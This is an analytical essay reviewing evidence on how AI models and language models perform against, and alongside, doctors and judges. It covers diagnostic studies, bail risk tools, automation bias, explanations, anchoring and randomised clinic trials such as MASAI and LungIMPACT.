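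Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs help first, what to do immediately and whether to admit someone, and naming the disease is secondary to these decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the Sheffield mathematician Wei Xing says that the study did not analyse which patients the model got wrong. A model that does better on average could still be worse for patients with unusual symptoms. In a separate test on written teaching cases, an earlier version of o1 was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

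Another of the study's experiments may matter more for a model that gives doctors a probability. Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's estimates of the probability of disease, before and after a test result, with those of 553 clinicians on five primary care cases. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than the model's. A patient's treatment may therefore depend partly on which clinician makes the estimate, much as a defendant's release depends on the judge.

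Studies of melanoma come closest to ordinary practice, because some of them tested doctors and models on patients as they came to the clinic. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled 11 such studies with more than 2,500 patients. Dermatologists had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2%, compared with 80.9% and 75.6% for the models. The models' sensitivity is highly uncertain, with a 95% interval from 64% to 95%. Most of the studies included only lesions that a doctor already suspected, so they provide little evidence about how a model would do on all the moles that patients worry about.

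The models' lead is 47 percentage points on simulated puzzles, 12 or 17 at emergency triage, and almost nothing in the skin clinic. The melanoma studies tested older image classifiers, mostly on a yes-or-no question that dermatologists answer every day. Nobody has also tested a current model in all three settings, so we can't tell from these results whether models do worse as conditions become more realistic.

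The French-led skin study provides more direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs can hurt a model. Researchers gave one version of PanDerm ordinary photographs and the patient's history as well as the magnified image of the lesion. Its accuracy on the nine diagnoses was 66%, compared with 72% for the version that saw only the magnified image, although a doctor would usually expect more information to help. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy partly to photographs that were more complex than those in the model's training data.

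### Amateurs, judges and risk scores

Court tools predict less well than the best medical models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, with AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. In studies of more than 500 people, nine sentencing tools had AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. Results from smaller studies varied more, and one AUC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Studies of court tools often use arrests or convictions to measure crime, so the tools partly predict whom the police will catch.

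Even a mediocre risk score could predict reoffending better than a judge. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked people with no legal training to predict reoffending from short descriptions of defendants, and the participants were about as accurate as the COMPAS risk score. The study became a popular argument against risk scores, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think its design explains much of the result. Participants learned immediately whether each prediction was right, so they could adjust the next one. A judge may wait months to find out, and never learns what a detained defendant would have done. In later studies without immediate feedback, people were considerably less accurate.

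The descriptions also contained only a few relevant facts, in the same format each time, while a judge has to find those facts in police reports, victims' statements and lawyers' arguments. The amateurs are therefore a poor stand-in for judges. Their success still counts against COMPAS, since people with a few facts and some practice could match a tool that uses such a long questionnaire.

Comparing a model with real judges is difficult because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done, a problem called selective labels. Researchers can avoid much of this problem when cases are assigned to judges at random. For example, two judges might each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 miss court or are arrested again. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 64 do. Because assignment was random, the two groups of 1,000 should be alike, so the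 strict judge's 100 extra detentions prevented about 26 failures.

A model could then choose 100 people to detain from the 900 whom the lenient judge released. Researchers know what all 900 did, so they don't have to guess the outcomes. If the model's choices include 45 of the 90 who failed, 45 failures remain among the 800 people still free. The strict judge also released 800 people, of whom 64 failed, so the model would cut failures by about 30% without detaining more people.

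The method cannot show what the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained would have done if released. If a model recommended releasing some of them, it would be relying on their recorded facts, and the judge may have seen something that was not recorded.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach in a 2018 study of bail decisions, and tried several assumptions about the people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed. In their simulation, a machine-learning model could cut crime, which here mostly means failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, it could cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

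The study also suggests where judges go wrong. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of risk instead of detaining the next most dangerous people. Judges tended to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people arrested for something minor and detaining low-risk people arrested for something serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did, presumably because it applied their usual policy without the variation from case to case.

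Some of these apparent mistakes may have been deliberate. A judge might release a mother who is likely to miss her hearing because jail would put her children into care. The simulation would count her release as a prediction error, even though the judge had predicted the risk correctly and released her for the children's sake. Kleinberg's team reduced this problem by studying bail, where judges could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The gains remained when the team allowed for judges who favoured defendants with jobs or spouses. No such adjustment would work for sentencing, where judges are also supposed to consider what the offender deserves.

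The result does not hold for the points scales that courts use. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations with the decisions of a judge who had not seen them. The recommendations were wrong more often than the judge's decisions and had a higher false positive rate, so following them automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

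### The case for letting the model decide

Meehl's book ends with an argument for letting a model decide when it has beaten doctors on the kind of case that a hospital sees every day. A doctor who overrules the model must believe that this case is different, and the hospital can check how often such beliefs have been right. If the doctor's record on those occasions is worse than the model's, the hospital should ignore the doctor, however confident they feel. Otherwise, keeping a human in charge means more missed cancers or, in court, more harmless people in jail, and the patients harmed may never have asked for a human to decide.

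The usual compromise is to show the model's answer to the person making the decision, but that person may still be less accurate than the model. This was true of clinicians in four of the seven medical comparisons that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

When a model outperforms experts in a comparison, this shows only that it was better on the cases tested. People chose those cases, prepared the inputs and decided which answers were correct. In practice, someone has to notice when a scan belongs to another patient or a defendant's record includes his brother's conviction, and the model may have no way to tell. A model's mistakes also affect more people. A dermatologist who cannot recognise melanoma on the sole of the foot endangers the patients of one clinic, but a model with the same weakness would miss it in every clinic that uses it.

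That is a good reason to limit what a model may decide and to keep checking it, but not to give humans a veto over everything. Ashesh Rambachan's 2024 analysis of the bail data Kleinberg used suggests a middle course. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing their decisions with a model's only where those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving the judges alone, while replacing every decision gave better or worse results depending on how one weighed crime against detention.

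A hospital that lets doctors veto the model can apply Meehl's test by recording each veto and the eventual diagnosis. If vetoes cause more harm than they prevent in a particular kind of case, the hospital should withdraw the veto for those cases but keep a doctor to check that the model has the right patient and scan.

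## Experiments in which professionals receive model advice

Researchers test whether people use a model's advice well by giving the same cases to people who see the advice, people who do not, and the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and a human made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

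The pooled results use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. Aided people beat unaided people by 0.64, which means that if scores follow a bell curve, the average aided person outscores about 74% of unaided people. But combinations of people and models did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both, by 0.46, where people were more accurate than the model, but fell short of the model by 0.54 where the model was more accurate.

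One of the pooled studies shows both results. Its participants worked on different tasks with models that were right 73% of the time. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with advice, which was still less accurate than the model. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice, which was more accurate than either the people or the model alone. Only the bird task therefore counts as a success, although advice improved people's accuracy more in the hotel task, by 14 points compared with 9.

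Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the model. Part of the difference probably also comes from the starting scores. People already outscored the model in the bird task, so any improvement on their score would have beaten both, but in the hotel task they needed to gain more than 18 points. Comparing a combination with the better of two measured scores is also slightly unfair to the combination, because luck is more likely to have raised the better score.

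epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises an article in *JAMA* which argues that supervision by physicians may make medical AI less accurate. The summary describes the 106 experiments as showing that collaboration made things worse when the model was better. That is true only in comparison with the model alone. In those same experiments, aided people beat unaided people by 0.74, more than the overall average. A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge should care mainly about that second comparison. Two of the article's four authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care.

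### Newer models and doctors

The overall pattern has held for newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI help again did better than people without it, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the model working alone, by 0.35. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the model working alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed some of the agents' errors.

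People gained more when they and the model handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the argument for dividing work between doctors and models, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Language models seem to help doctors less than they help people in general. In *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Feuerriegel reports a meta-analysis of 15 studies with 498 physicians, in which help from a language model improved diagnosis by 0.20 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with this help would outscore about 58% of those without it.

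*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied strict criteria and found only ten eligible studies. In the two that measured accuracy in a comparable way, aided clinicians were right 1.59 times as often as unaided clinicians, but the 95% interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the data are compatible with either a large harm or a large benefit. Two other studies, which scored diagnosis and treatment together, showed a gain of about five percentage points, but by the paper's calculation, a new study could find anything from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain.

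*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. The AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Wang and colleagues likewise found that aided clinicians did not always do better than the model alone. Advice therefore usually helps doctors, but they often still do worse than a strong model, and nobody yet has a good estimate of how large either effect is.

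### What happened when doctors used a chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known single result, though it tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now old. In late 2023, the researchers gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases without a physician, its median score was 92%.

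That 92% is a score for written reasoning, not the share of cases the model diagnosed correctly. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps. A physician who knew a relevant finding but did not write it down got no points for it. This may have favoured a model that writes everything down over a physician hurrying through six cases.

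The physicians also had to work out how to use the chatbot, while the researchers gave it each full case with a prompt they had refined in advance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that Goh and colleagues proposed several explanations for the gap but tested none of them. The physicians may have written poor prompts, or they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

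Everett, Bunning and colleagues later tested whether a better-designed system would help. Their trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians and a specially prompted version of GPT-4. The clinician and the model each analysed the case. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the model's analysis first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% without the model. The model alone averaged 87%.

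The design probably helped, but the trial does not show how much. The 75% came from the first answers of clinicians who later saw the model's analysis, so part of their improvement may have come from a second look. The participants were also more used to such tools, with about 39% using generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The gap between aided clinicians and the model was not statistically significant, but the model's score came from only 30 answers, too few to rule out a real difference.

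When clinicians revised their first answers, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Physicians also did better with a model's help when deciding what to do for a patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five such cases, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the model's help raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case.

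In a 2026 trial in Germany and Norway, a language model saved physicians time without reducing their errors. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that 82 physicians, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three difficult cases. Half used the model, Prof. Valmed, which European regulators have cleared for medical use. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time and they took 94 seconds per case, compared with 35.0% and 206 seconds for physicians using their ordinary resources.

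| Trial | Physicians | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 27 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician first | 43 | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Prof. Valmed | 82 | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Prof. Valmed was not very accurate. Its first choice was right 33.3% of the time, which is also the score of a system that always solves one of the three cases and always misses the other two. Physicians in the Prof. Valmed group had been right only 22% of the time before using it, so it improved on their memory, but not on the books and websites they would otherwise have used.

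Prof. Valmed also made the physicians more overconfident. Their average confidence in their answers rose from 39% before using it to 57% with it, while the share of correct answers rose from 22% to a third. Only 36% of them found it easy to correct mistakes while using the system.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is easiest to see when researchers plant wrong advice. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

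People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort, because they doubt their own skill, or because the advice changes what they see. A radiologist may find a faint shadow more suspicious if the software has predicted a tumour.

Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and discount good advice. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the model was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its output did not improve their diagnoses on average, while giving them the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists gave the model's reading too little weight, and they sometimes revised their judgments in the wrong direction because they double counted evidence that both they and the model had used.

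Experts may be especially prone to discounting model advice. The *JAMA* article summarised by epocrates reports that people showed an aversion to algorithms in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, and that this aversion was strongest among the most expert. A doctor can recall the reasons for their own opinion but often sees only a number from the model, so that opinion may feel better supported than it is.

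Researchers need to count both the bad advice that people accept and the good advice that they reject, because the same person can make both mistakes and a count of automation errors alone cannot show which is more common. In the invented example with 30 disagreements, the doctor who always deferred made as many automation errors as possible but was still right about more patients than the doctor who never deferred.

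### Explanations that persuade

An explanation might help people tell good advice from bad. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).

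Each member of the public classified 12 photographs as melanoma or a harmless mole. The model was right about ten of them. Its advice raised participants' accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, still below the model's 83.3%. Some participants saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images, or a written explanation from a language model. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed accuracy, in percentage points.

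| What participants saw | Model right | Model wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, and did not help them tell the two apart. In one case the model had mistaken an unusual mole for melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign. Someone without medical training had little chance of spotting the mistake.

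Persuasion still improved the average result because the model was usually right. Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanation would raise overall accuracy whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. But this calculation counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm. A higher average also does not help patients with an unusual condition that the model usually gets wrong.

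The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease from a photograph without a list of options. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the model and about 33% with it. A prediction without an explanation helped them most and written explanations helped least, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wrong advice barely reduced their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise.

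Part of this resilience may come from the difficulty of the task. Doctors who would be right about only one photograph in nine have few correct answers that bad advice could change. Medical students relied more on the model in the same task, so expertise probably matters too. But the physicians also didn't use much of the good advice. The model was right about 79% of the time, more than twice as often as the physicians were with its help. The right answer was among their three choices about 60% of the time, so they often seem to have listed the model's suggestion without putting it first.

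*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) found that 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately when the model's predictions came with explanations than when they saw the predictions alone. The benefit did not depend on how experienced they were. The dermatologists saw the two kinds of advice in separate phases, so practice may account for some of the gain.

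The meta-analyses don't settle whether explanations help people detect errors in a model's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis, but in 2026 they found a larger improvement over unaided people when the advice came with explanations. More persuasive explanations from newer models could produce that change even if people were no better at detecting errors. To test whether they were, an experiment has to report results separately for right and wrong advice, as Xu and colleagues did.

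### Which opinion comes first

People tend to stay close to the first opinion they encounter, a bias called anchoring. A doctor may anchor on the model's answer if they see it first, or on their own if they answer before seeing the model's.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to see the advice first or to answer first. Once both groups had seen the same information, their final accuracy was almost the same, for both the public and physicians. But those who saw the advice first seemed more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share the researchers classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first.

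That classification is a crude measure for physicians because it counts someone as deferential if they gave right answers only where the model was right. A physician with an 11.5% chance of solving any photograph would fail on both of two photographs 78% of the time, even without seeing the model's advice. The deferential group therefore includes many physicians who could not solve the cases, and a difference between groups may partly reflect chance.

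In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the model's analysis first scored slightly higher overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference.

The model also anchored on the clinicians' answers. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers and the case into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A second opinion is much less useful if it repeats the first, and a doctor may wrongly take the agreement as confirmation. Software can prevent this by generating the model's answer before it receives the doctor's.

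*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports, from an analysis of 52 clinical studies, that teams did better when clinicians considered the model's output alongside their own assessment than when one party finished and passed the case to the other. Although this seems to count against making doctors answer first, it may be compatible with that practice, because a doctor who writes down an opinion and then reconsiders it with the advice in view still weighs both together at the end.

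Whether doctors should answer before or after seeing the model's answer depends on how often the model is right when it and the doctor disagree. Suppose doctors who answer first adopt the model's answer in 50% of disagreements, doctors who see it first adopt it in 70%, and neither group can tell good advice from bad. The table shows how many of 100 yes-or-no disagreements each group would settle correctly.

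| Disagreements in which the model is right | Doctor answers first | Doctor sees advice first |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 50 | 62 |
| 30 of 100 | 50 | 42 |

Showing the advice first is better in the first row and worse in the second. GPT-4 was much stronger than the clinicians on the written cases, which may be why seeing its advice first helped there. If a hospital does not yet know how its model compares with its doctors, asking for the doctor's opinion first also gives it the record of disagreements it needs to find out, though this takes some extra time on each case.

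### Amateurs predicting crime with advice

The best-known experiments on court predictions used members of the public in place of judges. In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and showed some of them a model's risk estimates. The workers who saw the estimates still predicted less accurately than the model. They could not reliably judge the model's accuracy or their own.

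The risk estimates also tended to raise participants' predictions for black defendants and lower them for white ones. A model could therefore increase racial disparities through the way people respond to it, even if its errors were equally common in both groups, and testing the model alone would not detect this.

Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found a much weaker response to advice in another 2019 experiment, in which members of the public predicted reoffending from short descriptions. Machine advice changed only 7% of their predictions, so it could have raised accuracy by at most seven percentage points. Participants who changed a prediction tended to switch to predicting that the defendant would not reoffend. They did not follow the advice more when they were told whether each defendant had reoffended.

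These participants had less to gain from model advice than the doctors did, because court scores are only moderately accurate, while the doctors' model was right four times out of five. But rejecting most advice shows good judgement only if people reject the right pieces, and participants in Green and Chen's experiment could not tell which advice to reject.

Advice can also change what people are trying to achieve. In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 members of the public, Green and Chen found that showing participants a risk assessment made their predictions more accurate, but also led them to give more weight to risk when deciding whom to detain. If judges did the same, the score would in effect lower the threshold for detention without anyone deciding to lower it.

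### What test cases leave out

Most research on language models in medicine uses invented or simplified tasks. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 clinical studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, found that most measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients.

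Disease is usually far rarer in practice than in experiments, so a model's warning is less likely to be right. Half the photographs that Xu and colleagues showed the public were of melanomas. If the model was equally accurate on melanomas and harmless moles, about 83% of its melanoma warnings were right. In a clinic where 2% of moles are melanomas, only 9% of its warnings would be right. People who learned to follow the warnings in the experiment would follow about ten false ones for each true one in the clinic. Doctors would probably notice and start to ignore the warnings, including some of the true ones.

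Written cases also spare the doctor much of the work of diagnosis, because someone has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to include. Goh and colleagues replaced the technical name of a rash with a plain description so that the name would not give away the diagnosis. A doctor in a clinic may never look for the rash, or may see it without recognising it, and the model cannot use a finding that nobody has entered.

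Advice given during a consultation may affect which facts the doctor collects. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised experiment in which a model made spoken suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and reports signs of over-reliance. An early wrong suggestion could do more harm during a consultation than in a written case, because a doctor who accepts it may stop asking the questions that would disprove it.

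The experiments also had lower stakes than real decisions, since no patient died if a participant was wrong and no lawyer later asked why a doctor had ignored a warning. In practice, fear of blame could make doctors accept more warnings than they did in the experiments, or distrust any answer they cannot justify on their own. Judges probably face more pressure to detain than to release, because the news covers violent crimes by released defendants but usually not the jailing of harmless people.

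Both GPT-4 diagnosis trials lasted an hour per participant, so they could not show the effects of a long shift or of months with the same system. A tired doctor may find it easier to accept the model's answer than to check it. The participants were also volunteers, and 91% of those in the second trial were open to using AI for complex reasoning before it began. Clinicians who would not have volunteered may respond differently when their hospital installs the system for everyone.

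## Randomised trials in clinics

A randomised trial in a working clinic avoids many of these problems. Chance decides which patients, doctors or days get the model, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Diseases occur at their usual rates, staff have their normal workload, and researchers can follow patients to see how they fare. But serious outcomes are rare, so these trials need many patients and often take several years, and the model may be out of date by the time the results appear.

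### One radiologist or two

The largest of these trials is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results, published in *The Lancet* in January. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard.

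In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images. In both groups, radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests. The software determined how many radiologists read each mammogram but did not decide any cases itself, unlike some deferral systems, which let the model decide the easy ones.

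The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at the screening, and others grew afterwards. The table combines the final results with the detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies.

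| Result | With the model | Two radiologists, no model |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% with the model and 2.0% without it, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists with the model found more cancers at the same false positive rate, so a woman they recalled was about a fifth more likely to have cancer than one recalled without the model.

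Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the model also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. That saving follows almost directly from the rule and implies that only about one mammogram in eight went to a second reader.

The rise in cancers found is harder to explain, because the rule reduced the number of readings by radiologists. The marks on the images may have drawn radiologists' attention to cancers they would have overlooked. They may also have looked more carefully at mammograms they knew were in the highest-risk group. The trial tested the scores and the marks together, so it cannot separate their effects.

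### What a non-inferiority result permits

Most trials test whether a new method is better, but a non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. The MASAI researchers set a margin of 20%, so the model would fail unless they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than the control group's.

The rate of interval cancers in the model group was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The model passed because the top of that range was just below the limit of 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and an 18% increase would mean about three extra cancers per 10,000 women.

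Anyone who accepts the 20% margin can therefore accept the new way of reading as a replacement for two radiologists. It frees almost half of radiologists' reading time, which is valuable in a country short of breast radiologists. But the result does not show that the model prevents interval cancers. The model group had 82 and the other group had 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reports that the model reduces later diagnoses by 12%. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the reduction non-significant. The model group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, but Gommers and colleagues present those counts only as description.

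The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the model group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It rose mostly because the radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. On these estimates, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years if screening had missed them.

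Some of the extra cancers would have appeared later, and those women may benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The European panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a cancer that would have stayed harmless could look the same. The next round of screening should provide better evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in that group if the model brought diagnoses forward.

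How well the rule works also depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions on stored mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under the MASAI rule, a single radiologist would have had to find the other 12.9% or 6.5%. Both versions also gave a score of 10 to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, so sending a mammogram to two radiologists does not guarantee that either will recall the woman.

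In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Jessie Gommers says that the trial, MASAI, does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still read every mammogram. The evidence on reading by the model alone comes from ScreenTrustCAD, which compared different ways of reading the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the model alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04.

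### Faster X-ray reports, the same wait for a scan

LungIMPACT, a trial at five English NHS trusts, also used a model for a fixed task. The software checked chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer and moved suspicious ones to the front of the queue for a radiologist's report. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, an interview study that ran alongside the trial, explains that the trial used the software on randomly chosen weekdays. *Impact of immediate AI enabled patient triage to chest CT*, the trial's ISRCTN registration, states the researchers' hypothesis that the software would change when patients had a CT scan, which gives a more detailed image, and therefore when doctors diagnosed the cancer.

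Nick Woznitza and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays, and doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients. The table shows the median times reported by UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the research.

| Time from X-ray to | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
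| Fast-tracked CT scan | 6 days | 7 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 44 days | 46 days |

The differences for fast-tracked scans and diagnosis were not statistically significant. The wait for a CT scan was longer than the wait for a diagnosis, presumably because the scan figure includes many patients whose scans were not urgent and who did not have cancer.

The software saved 13 hours on a path that took 53 days, or about 1%. Even instant reports would have saved less than two days. Saving time at one step also may not shorten the whole path. Suppose a hospital can scan 20 patients a day and has 600 waiting, so each waits about 30 days. Faster reports let patients join the queue half a day earlier, but the hospital still scans only 20 a day. If staff book appointments each morning, a report that arrives on Tuesday evening leads to the same appointment as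 one that arrives early on Wednesday.

Woznitza told UCLH, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Someone has to tell the patient, book the scan, find a clinic appointment and bring together the specialists who agree on a diagnosis. The NHS standard is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that quickly, fewer than the number who turned out to have cancer. Dividing 477 by the trial's 93,326 X-rays would not give a success rate, because most of those X-rays would not have called for an urgent scan.

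The researchers want a flag to trigger the CT booking and specialist referral before the patient leaves the department. That would extend the fixed rule to the steps that cause most of the delay. It would also send patients with false alarms for scans, and they would take scan slots from other patients unless hospitals added scanners or staff. LungIMPACT did not test this.

The trial also suggests that the software could pick out X-rays for a second look. In 53 of the patients with cancer, the software had flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report did not mention an abnormality. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both judged the X-ray abnormal. A second look might have brought some diagnoses forward by weeks, far more than 13 hours. But the software and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and experts carried out about 28,000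 reviews of disagreements, more than 500 for each of the 53 cancers. A hospital could reduce the number by reviewing only the X-rays that the software alone had flagged.

### Better notes in Kenya

AI Consult is a language-model tool with a much broader purpose. It is built into the patient record system of Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested it in 2025 with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers gave the tool to 52 of the 103 officers, chosen at random.

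The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. As the officer typed, the tool checked the record and showed green for no problem, yellow for a minor one or red for a critical one, with advice on diagnosis and treatment. Officers could ignore any of it.

Kenyan family physicians then reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as an improvement in decisions. That may be right, but the reviewers were judging what the officers wrote, and the software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record. The written plan could therefore improve without any change in the patient's care.

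The more direct measures of care show little change. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% of those whose officer had the tool got antibiotics, compared with 79% of the others. Officers with and without the tool did not differ significantly in how often they prescribed antibiotics correctly, gave malaria drugs unnecessarily, started treatment for high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real effect. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

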